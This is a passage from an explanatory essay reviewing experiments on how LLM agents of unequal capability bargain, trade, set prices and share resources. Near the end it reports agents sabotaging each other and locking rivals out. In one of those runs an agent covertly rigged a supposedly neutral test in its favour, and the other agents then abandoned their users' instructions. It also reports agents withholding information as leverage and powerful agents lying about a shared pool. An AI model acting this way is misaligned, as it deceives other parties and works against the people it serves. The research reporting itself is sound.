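More capable agents increased joint efficiency, the share of the possible joint surplus that the agents obtain, but they also took more from weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues found that play shifts from fair to exploitative as capability increases, and that some current models are already past that point. They concluded that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, which would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

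### How to tell when a share is unfair

To say that an agent took too much, one needs a standard for how much it should have taken. A Princeton senior thesis from the same project, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used an exploitation index, which compares the outcome of a game with a standard of fairness. For items and treaties, the standard was the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two agents' payoffs and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they get if they fail to agree, it selects the deal that maximises

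$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

The product is small if either agent gains very little, so the rule favours deals that benefit both. Suppose two agents divide four items and get nothing if they can't agree.

| Item | Worth to the strong agent | Worth to the weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

The Nash solution gives A and B to the strong agent and C and D to the weak one. Their payoffs are 8 and 7, and the product, 56, is higher than for any other division. If the strong agent talks the weak one into giving up D, the payoffs become 9 and 4. Compared with the fair payoffs, the strong agent gains 1 and the weak one loses 3.

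Whether this is predation depends on how the weak agent would have fared bargaining with another weak agent that had the same tastes as the strong one. Suppose the strong agent gets 9 and the weak agent gets 4. If two weak agents would have bargained so badly that they got only 4 each, the strong agent raised the total from 8 to 13 and kept all of the increase, which is extraction. If they would have got 6 each, the strong agent raised the total by only 1 and left the weak agent with 2 less, which is predation. Joint efficiency and exploitation rise together in both cases, so Zhang and colleagues' finding that they do is compatible with either.

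The Nash solution also takes the consequences of disagreement as given. If two agents are splitting 10 and get nothing without a deal, it gives them 5 each. If the strong agent can make the weak one lose 4 by refusing, it gives the strong agent 7 and the weak one 3. An index based on this standard would therefore not count a split of 7 and 3 as exploitation, even if the strong agent obtained it by a threat. This is the problem Mohseni raised about peaceful agreements, and it makes the index better at detecting exploitation by skill than by force.

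For participatory budgeting, the thesis used Lindahl cost sharing, which charges each participant according to how much it values the last unit of the shared good. When the two Atlantises buy the ideal 36 units of defence, the last unit is worth two thirds of its cost to Big and one third to Little, so Big should pay 24 and Little 12. At those prices, each country would independently choose a total of 36 units. By this standard, an agent can exploit the others by free riding, even if it takes nothing from them.

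The results for treaties are less clear than the overall trend. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. However, the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while scarcity in participatory budgeting made coordination the bigger problem. A treaty might protect a weak agent because the same terms bind both sides, whereas each item goes to only one of them. But because the results conflict, relying on this protection would be unwise.

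Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help the weak ones either. In the thesis's preliminary experiments with more than two agents, coalitions and focal points (obvious proposals that others can rally around) sometimes increased the advantage of being more capable. More competition lowered the agents' combined payoff. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that at high levels of competition, the effect of greater capability no longer had a consistent direction.

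Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model more computing power for reasoning didn't reliably improve its bargaining. Hammond and colleagues had worried that rich owners could buy an advantage this way. At least in these games, owners seem to gain more by switching to a better model than by paying for more reasoning from the same one.

### A market with real goods

In Project Deal, Anthropic tested how unequal agents trade people's real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Four markets ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the company's smallest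 model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Haiku's users made fewer deals and got worse prices. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a big difference given that the average person took part in about 5.4 deals in the market that counted. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across all 782 deals, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05.

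The estimates imply the following differences in price, if the effects of the two agents simply add up.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with a deal between two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | the same |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

Two equally matched agents would agree on nearly the same price whichever model they ran on, but a Haiku user loses about $2.50 by dealing with an Opus user instead of another Haiku user. This loss alone doesn't establish predation, because the price only determines how the two people divide the gain from a deal, and Opus agents may also have made deals that two Haiku agents would have missed. Suppose a typical purchase between equals leaves the buyer $10 better off. Paying an Opus seller $2.68 more would reduce that gain to $7.32, so a Haiku user would need about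 37% more such purchases to gain as much in total.

Anthropic didn't run an all-Haiku market, so we don't know how many deals Haiku agents would have made without Opus agents present. The mixed markets contained some deals between two Haiku agents, but these may not be typical of an all-Haiku market, because Opus agents may have taken the best opportunities. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents did find better opportunities, this could also exaggerate their measured effect on prices.

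People with worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their Opus market and 11 their Haiku market, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This removes one restraint on a dominant agent, because people who think their deals are fair have no reason to refuse the next one or to go elsewhere. The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs, by contrast, could see their own payoffs and were unhappy with them.

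Telling an agent to be aggressive didn't help much. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and had an agent trade it for one they might like. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent could tell which of two books the owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short of its potential mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. A more skilful negotiator may therefore add little to the traders' combined gains if it doesn't know what its owner wants.

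Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Reruns like these could also provide the baseline that Project Deal lacked.

### What a weak agent gets from an equal

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides a baseline for one pair of models. In its game, a buyer and a seller bargain over how many units to trade and for what total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but the seller doesn't. They take turns making offers, and each agent's payoff shrinks by an announced percentage with every extra round. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 of these negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

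The experiment paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, and each model with itself. The table shows the weaker model's share of the surplus.

| Role of GPT-5-mini | Against another GPT-5-mini | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Seller | 58.1% | 47.7% |

Averaged over both roles, GPT-5-mini's share fell from 50% against an equal to about 41% against GPT-5.2. The stronger model didn't make up for this by enlarging the surplus, as mixed pairs obtained 96.8% of what was possible and matched pairs 96.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the weaker agent could otherwise have traded with its equal, it ends up below that baseline, which is fairly mild predation. If GPT-5.2 was its only possible trading partner, the baseline is no deal, and 41% of the surplus is a substantial gain.

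Matched GPT-5-mini pairs were already quite efficient, so a stronger partner could add little. Much weaker models have more room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini obtained only 84.6% of the possible surplus when bargaining with itself, or about 42% for each side averaged over both roles. If a strong partner raised the total to 99%, GPT-4o-mini would need a share of about 43% to do equally well. If it got 41%, as GPT-5-mini did, it would be slightly worse off. A very weak agent could therefore benefit from a stronger partner that exploited it somewhat less than GPT-5.2 exploited GPT-5-mini.

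Weak agents can also harm each other without a strong agent present. In negotiations between copies of the same model, the lowest tier of models agreed to deals that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, even though their instructions said not to. The middle tier did so 0.6% of the time, and the top tier never did. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 36.2%. Such an agent would be an obvious target for a stronger one, but Liang and Xu tested only one pair of unequal models from the same maker, and neither model was this weak.

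Delay complicates the claim that capable agents increase the joint surplus. In the theoretical benchmark, agents reach a deal in 1.25 rounds on average. The weakest tier took 2.75 rounds and the strongest took 3.25. Before losses from delay are counted, the strongest tier obtained 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest 91.0%. Counting those losses changes the order considerably. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, drops from 98.7% to 50.8%, lower than any of the weakest models.

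Some of this delay is a bargaining tactic. When GPT-5.2 was selling to GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did in the opposite pairing, and earned $931 on average, compared with $680. Holding out like this would waste a lot of value if each round meant another week without supplies, but almost none if a round took two seconds. Liang and Xu treat their discounting as a stress test rather than a literal estimate of the value lost by waiting.

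### When the maker matters more than the ranking

A model's general capability isn't always a good guide to how well it will bargain against a model from another company. Liang and Xu paired the top models from the three makers in every combination. The last column of the table averages each model's results as buyer and seller, so 50% is an even split.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
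|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60.2% | 27.3% | 43.7% |

Qwen3-Max did reasonably well as a buyer but very badly as a seller. It tended to respond to offers by passively adding a margin to its costs, while Gemini-3-Pro often opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. This opening was less useful when Gemini-3-Pro faced a copy of itself. The buyer got 53.9% in those negotiations, which gave little indication of how well Gemini-3-Pro would do against other models.

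Liang and Xu concluded that a model's maker is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability is. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because Zhang's study covered models of very different quality, while Liang and Xu's three were all top models. A trend that holds across 30 models may not predict well which of two nearly equal models will gain more. Even in Liang and Xu's data, the effects of maker and capability were similar in size. When models from different makers swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, and when the two GPT models swapped roles, it changed by about 17.

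Other studies find that some models consistently beat others. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some leading models could systematically exploit weaker ones across several negotiation games, although cognitive biases persisted. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases, larger models negotiated better, but mostly when selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the price reductions obtained by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6%. Project Deal found almost equal advantages for buyers and sellers, so this asymmetry may depend on the market or the models.

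These results make it harder to tell which agent in a mixed population is dominant. If Gemini-3-Pro can beat a similarly capable model mainly by making bold demands, the agent that takes the most may be the most aggressive rather than the most intelligent. An owner might not discover this by testing an agent against copies of itself.

### Bargaining power that models don't use

Each side's cost of delay affected the split far more than the model's capability did. In the negotiations between copies of the same model, the announced costs of delay accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain, and capability accounted for 8%. When Liang and Xu matched the two GPT models with each other and with themselves, the buyer got about 67% if it was the more patient side and about 26% if the seller was. An agent whose owner has savings or another supplier can wait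 longer, so a gap in resources could easily outweigh a gap in skill.

Yet the models used this advantage less than they could have. When the seller was much more patient, in theory the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus, but buyers received 40.2% on average. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have received about 91%, but it received 70.9%. All nine models split the surplus more equally than theory predicts. The less patient side therefore did better than it would have against a perfectly rational opponent.

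*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) similarly found that models largely ignored their own leverage in six scenarios that gave one side more power. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) identifies a possible reason. Its agents could usually say what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use this knowledge to trade one concession for another over several turns. They tended to accommodate the latest offer, and opening offers had a lasting influence. Giving the agents a template for proposing exchanges made their proposals clearer but not more effective.

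This may protect weak agents only temporarily. A model that learned to use its leverage fully could push a buyer in the weaker position from around 40% of the surplus towards 13%, without any change in resources or force. Zhang and colleagues' finding that more capable models take more gives some reason to expect this. But if models share the surplus because their makers trained them to be fair, greater skill might not change their behaviour. The experiments don't show whether agents fail to notice their leverage or decline to use it.

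Announced patience matters, whereas aggressive instructions made little difference in Project Deal. A known difference in the cost of waiting changes what happens if the other side refuses, but telling an agent to be aggressive doesn't. Owners can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their patience. When waiting was moderately costly for the seller, seven of the nine models earned more for their owners if told to act as if waiting cost less than it did. When waiting cost the seller little, acting as if it cost more brought no average gain for any model.

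Instructions can also matter more when people work hard on them. Liang and Xu cite an open competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that carried out more than 180,000 negotiations. The strategy in those instructions was a central influence on the results. An owner with a weaker model might make up for some of the disadvantage with better instructions, but the owner of the stronger model could write better instructions too.

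### A price leader that helps its rivals

Agents can affect each other's share without negotiating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied four sellers that set prices for similar products over 200 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. Each seller ran on Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Lee tested every market with a single model, every even split between two models, and a market with one seller on each model, repeating each arrangement 20 times.

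A unit cost 1.00 to make. Fully competitive sellers would charge 1.33, and a cartel would charge 2.05. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and then lowered its price, but usually stopped higher than other models did. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22% of the time in the round after a rival undercut them. DeepSeek sellers exploited this by charging slightly less. In markets with two sellers of each kind, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79.

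Those six cents were enough for DeepSeek to earn much more than Gemini. DeepSeek's profit was 87% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, while Gemini's was 59% of the way. DeepSeek did far better than in markets with only DeepSeek sellers, where profits were just 24% of the way because the sellers kept undercutting each other. Gemini did somewhat worse than in markets with only Gemini sellers, where profits were 72% of the way.

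A high price resembles a public good for the sellers, though not a pure one, because some of DeepSeek's extra customers come from Gemini. Still, the leader bears most of the cost, much as Big Atlantis pays for Little's defence. Lee's results also match an older economic theory of price leadership, in which the followers gain more than the leader.

It is the opposite of a public good for the buyers. The table gives the sellers' combined profit and the buyers' surplus, which is how much more the purchases were worth to the buyers than they paid.

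| Market | Average price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 1.51 | 0.439 | 0.861 | 1.300 |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.674 | 0.573 | 1.247 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 0.764 | 0.353 | 1.117 |
| One seller of each kind | 1.41 | 0.335 | 0.978 | 1.313 |

Replacing two DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raises the sellers' profit by about half but cuts the buyers' surplus by a third. The combined total falls because some buyers stop buying. An experimenter who measured only the sellers' profit would find that the price leader had benefited the group. If the buyers are the weaker agents, they end up much worse off than they would have been without it.

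This is weak evidence of what a dominant seller would do, because Lee used each company's cheapest model and kept its reasoning to a minimum. Gemini led because it started high and stopped responding, a habit that isn't known to reflect greater skill. A more capable seller might have noticed that it was losing sales over six cents. It might also have been better at punishing undercutters, which could have won it a larger share or made the high price more secure.

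A market's behaviour sometimes depends on its least predictable member. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. Two GPT sellers were usually enough to keep prices changing across the whole market. They kept adjusting towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals treated these movements as signals and responded. A capable agent in a mixed population may therefore be unable to establish a stable arrangement, good or bad, if the others don't react to it sensibly.

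*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which one agent kept its price high and a second profited by staying just below it. This worked best when the agents could see each other's prices. When the researchers hid the prices, the second agent could no longer undercut the first as precisely. It instead learned from its own profits and followed the first agent's price up and down, and the average price fell from 0.36 to 0.26.

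## AI agents that share resources and work

In a negotiation, more capable models tend to increase the joint surplus and take a larger share of it. But agents that share a codebase or a job queue often affect each other without negotiating. If capability made agents more cooperative, a dominant agent might benefit the others. Experiments so far don't support a general rule that more capable agents are either more or less cooperative.

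Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of simple learning programs on two games. In the gathering game, players collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. Firing earns nothing directly but gives the shooter time alone with the apples. In the hunting game, two wolves chase their prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. Programs with larger neural networks fired more often in the gathering game but hunted alone less often in the hunting game.

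Leibo and colleagues argue that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behavior is harder. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Extra capacity therefore led to aggression in the apple game and cooperation in the hunting game, although both could have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The players also learned to fire most when apples were scarce. These networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, but experiments with language models have also found that the effect of capability depends on the task.

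### When helping costs nothing

A group can fail because its members won't help each other, or because they do their own work badly. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. Ten copies of the same model each held different pieces of information, 100 in total. Each agent always had two tasks to complete, and each task required four pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece, and agents could send copies for free and keep the originals. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. An agent gained nothing by withholding information, so this wasn't a social dilemma.

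A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks (17% of the program's total), while groups of the less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50%). Across eight models, a group's output correlated only weakly with the model's public rating (0.16), though that sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

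Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggested that they were unwilling to help. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit their work, so a low score suggested incompetence.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
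|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

By this test, o3 could do the work but didn't share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but did the work badly. o3's private notes support this reading. About 39% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks.

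o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, yet its notes almost never mentioned withholding, and it had answered about 95% of requests when nothing was automated. The software asked every agent listed as holding a missing piece, so o3-mini may have received more requests than it could handle. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is therefore weaker evidence that capability reduces cooperation than it appears from their overall scores.

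Other results are also mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were more likely to free ride in public goods games. But in a test by Anthropic, four agents had to choose between two options when each knew something important that the others didn't. Groups running on its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, whichever model it ran on, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and weighed information.

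When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced many conflicting changes that were never merged into the shared code. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while also doing real work on shared files. A dominant agent that worked like Opus 4.8 might not harm the others, but it wouldn't help them much.

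### Competing for a scarce resource

Charging points and places in a queue, unlike information, can run out. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. If too many tried, it overloaded. The agents could see how many had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, but didn't know its capacity. An agent won a round by using the resource when there was room or staying away when there wasn't.

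Johnson varied the sophistication of the populations by changing whether the agents ran on different models, learned from their results, and formed tribes with similar agents. Sophistication didn't mean larger models, and all the models were very small, with 124 to 410 million parameters. The simplest population was a set of independent coin flips, which caused the least overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents. When it could serve more than that, the most sophisticated populations did best, with almost no overload.

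This comparison favors the coin flips because Johnson set each coin's chance of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which the other agents could not calculate. To see how much this matters, suppose that seven agents know nothing about the capacity and each tries half the time.

| Agents the resource can serve | Overload if the coins match the capacity | Overload if each agent tries half the time |
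|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The agents in the last column have no intelligence but produce the same crossover. When only one agent could use the resource, Johnson's most sophisticated population overloaded it 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% in the table. The crossover may therefore mostly show the value of knowing how scarce a resource is. Johnson also cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse than smaller ones in the same game. That result is more direct evidence that capability can hurt.

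Some agents did very well while the group failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, those that followed their model's forecast won 84% of rounds in the population with tribes. Because the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, they must have won mostly by staying away from it. They took nothing from the others, so their success isn't extraction or predation.

Agents can also overload a resource because they are too alike. When resources were scarce, Johnson's worst population was seven identical agents that learned, because they could all move together. Anthropic saw an extreme version of this when agents that couldn't coordinate flooded a shared job queue with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A mixed population may be less prone to this, as long as its agents don't all think of the same solution.

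### When owners ask for selfish agents

How an agent treats a group also depends on what its owner asks for. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas. They requested selfish strategies in half the prompts and strategies that served the group in the other half. The models turned their strategies into short programs, which played in groups of 4 to 256.

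Groups generally did worse as the share of selfish programs rose, but how much worse depended on the model and the game. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of selfish Gemini programs did well because those programs cooperated until near the end. Groups with a majority of selfish GPT programs earned almost the lowest total possible. When the programs harvested a shared resource, however, large groups of Gemini programs did badly. Groups of 64 achieved only about half of the possible welfare, even when every program was meant to serve the group.

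Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. The table shows the groups' eventual total payoffs on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups. In the public goods game, this was partly because the rules doubled all contributions and divided them equally, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also gave cooperative programs a better chance of playing only with each other.

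By the end, selfish GPT programs made up 65% of the population in the large public goods groups and 80% in the collective risk groups. They spread by earning more than the programs around them, even as everyone's earnings, including their own, collapsed.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

If owners want incompatible things, their agents can't all succeed, however cooperative they are. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first they didn't know about each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and gave the agents up to four hours.

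With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs still ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly locking the others out or never reached a settlement. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

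The newer models were better at making peace, but they weren't always better at avoiding force. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and agreed to a truce only after reversing the lockout. Anthropic concluded that good social behaviour doesn't automatically come with other capabilities, and that models better at carrying out tasks may resort to force sooner.

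A truce can also favour the agent that is best at setting its terms. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. In one of these runs, the agent using Rust privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. At least two users would have been disappointed in any case, but a random draw would have given each user an equal chance of getting what they asked for.

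The three agents were equally skilled and had the same power to lock each other out, so each had reason to fear the others. A much more skilled agent might choose a test whose bias the others wouldn't recognise. If it alone had administrator rights, it wouldn't need their agreement.

### What groups of copies leave out

Most of these studies compare groups whose agents all run on the same model. They help predict what would happen if every owner upgraded to a better model, but an agent is dominant when only its owner has upgraded. An agent among equals has nobody weaker to exploit. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS, for example, exploited naive learners but cooperated with copies of itself.

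A bad result in a uniform group can also be misleading. Suppose that in Yadav and colleagues' task, nine agents cooperate perfectly and one never shares any of the ten pieces it starts with. About 35% of new tasks will need at least one of those pieces. Agents can't replace a task until they complete it, so both of each cooperating agent's task slots soon fill with impossible tasks. Over 20 rounds, the nine cooperating agents would complete fewer than 4 tasks each on average, while the withholding agent would still complete about 20. The group's total would be about 53, roughly a quarter of what perfect cooperation achieves.

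This is more extreme than o3's behaviour, since o3 answered about 60% of requests. But it shows how much damage one agent can do without being more skilled than the others or being harmed itself. When all ten agents withhold information, each is harmed by the others' withholding, so the group's low score doesn't show how well a lone withholder could do.

Some experiments mix agents, but without putting a single strong model among weaker ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which an agent sometimes joined a majority that followed a different strategy. Contestants supplied only the code around the language model, so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) came closer by having DeepSeek-V3 and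 the weaker GPT-4o-mini share a resource. The ratios of DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4o-mini agents were four to one and two to three, so there was always more than one strong agent.

An agent can come to dominate others without being more capable. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had groups of learning agents with no built-in differences play the game of chicken in random pairs, knowing only whom they were facing. All 300 groups developed a hierarchy in which some agents regularly gave way to others, and most of these hierarchies were unique. When some of the trained agents joined untrained ones, the untrained agents learned the same ranking.

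### One agent with the power to take everything

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent in a group of four more power than the rest but no more skill, since all four ran on the same model. The agents shared a pool worth 120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to 120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than 12. In the most unequal version without deception, three "peasants" could each take up to 30, and then a "king" could take any amount of what remained.

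Even a selfish king had good reason to wait. An agent got a third of a point for each unit it took, while each unit left in the pool gave a quarter of a point to each of the four agents. If the peasants took nothing, a king that took the whole pool in the first round would get 40 points and end the game. A king that left the pool alone would get 30 points every round, or 360 over the game. It could get 370 by waiting until the last round and then taking everything, as Olson's stationary bandit would if it knew when it had to leave.

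In the runs of GPT-4o and o3 that lasted all twelve rounds, the king took little until the end and then took a large share. Other kings destroyed the pool almost immediately.

| Model | Share of the remaining pool the king took | Rounds survived with a king | Group payoff with four equals | Group payoff with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12.0 | 1,052 | 953 |
| o3 | 42% | 7.2 | 929 | 551 |
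| GPT-5 | 38% | 3.8 | 925 | 185 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 2.0 | 920 | 62 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 1.2 | 611 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 1.0 | 1,032 | 42 |

The worst kings also harmed themselves. A member of an equal GPT-4o-mini group earned 258 on average, while the whole group with a king earned only 42, so the king must have earned far less than an equal member would have. For the peasants, this was predation if they could otherwise have shared the pool as equals, but greed alone can't explain it because the king lost too.

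Borah tested eleven models, with five runs in each condition. On average, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds fell by 72.7% when a king replaced one of the equals. It fell by 34.5% when the powerful agent was only a "boss", who moved last but could take no more than 30. It fell by 87.3% when the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. Even GPT-4o's groups, which always lasted twelve rounds with an honest king, did so in only 60% of runs when the king could lie.

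A king that knew how to preserve the pool didn't always do so. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on all 50 questions, yet the pool collapsed almost at once when the same model was king. GPT-5 groups also collapsed much sooner than groups running on the older GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Flash, a lightweight model, was the most restrained king, taking 15% of what the others left, and its groups always survived. The king's disposition seems to have mattered more than its general ability.

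### Different models at the same table

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested groups that combined two different models. Six players started with 40 units each and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target was 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The experiment covered every pairing of five models, with each model holding one to five of the six seats, and ran 1,500 mixed games.

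Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed 2 per round. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. xAI's Grok 4.20 contributed much more than its share, often continuing after the pool had reached the target. The table shows what would happen if the agents followed these patterns exactly, the risk of catastrophe were 90%, and Grok contributed 30.

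| Group | Pool | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Six Gemini agents | 120 | 20 each |
| Six Qwen agents | 108 | 2.2 each |
| Five Gemini agents and one Qwen | 118 | Gemini 2.0 each, Qwen 2.2 |
| Five Qwen agents and one Grok | 120 | Qwen 22 each, Grok 10 |

Changing one agent can therefore ruin a successful group or rescue a failing one, so averaging the results of single-model groups would not predict how a mixed group does. In the actual games, all-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen does as much damage here as a predator would, but it also loses, because keeping its last 2 units reduces its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

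One Grok agent was enough for five Qwen agents to reach the target in most games. Once the others have contributed 18 each, a Grok agent that contributes 30 at a 90% risk is acting in its own interest, because it keeps 10, while contributing nothing would leave it with an expected 4. The group is then privileged in Olson's sense. At a 50% risk, contributing nothing would leave the Grok agent with an expected 20, so contributing 30 would be either generous or a mistake.

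Grok's other games suggest it wasn't making this calculation. Groups of Grok agents paid an average of 37 each even when there was no risk. The other models took advantage of this habit, much as Little Atlantis takes advantage of Big Atlantis's spending. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which normally paid about 20 when there was any risk, paid only 10.5 when playing with five Grok agents. All the other models earned more than Grok when they played with it.

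The experiment by Huynh and colleagues shows that an agent can provide a public good out of habit. Grok's generosity didn't depend on greater wealth, since all the agents started with the same amount. But the experiment didn't rank the models by capability, so Grok's generosity isn't evidence about how the strongest agent in a group would behave.

How owners judge their agents affects which behaviours survive. Huynh and colleagues used the results to simulate owners who copy agents that earn more. In a population of six that plays as a single group, this favours Qwen, because whoever contributes least always earns more than the rest of the group. At a 90% risk, the resulting groups reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model is chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixes between groups, selection favours Gemini when the risk is moderate or high.

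Willis and colleagues varied how many agents shared the same good and found that larger groups did worse. Huynh and colleagues instead kept each table at six agents and varied how many agents owners could compare. An owner who only checks whether an agent beat the others at its table may keep the one that made them all fail. Comparing it with agents at other tables makes that failure much easier to see.

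## What keeps a dominant agent from exploiting the others

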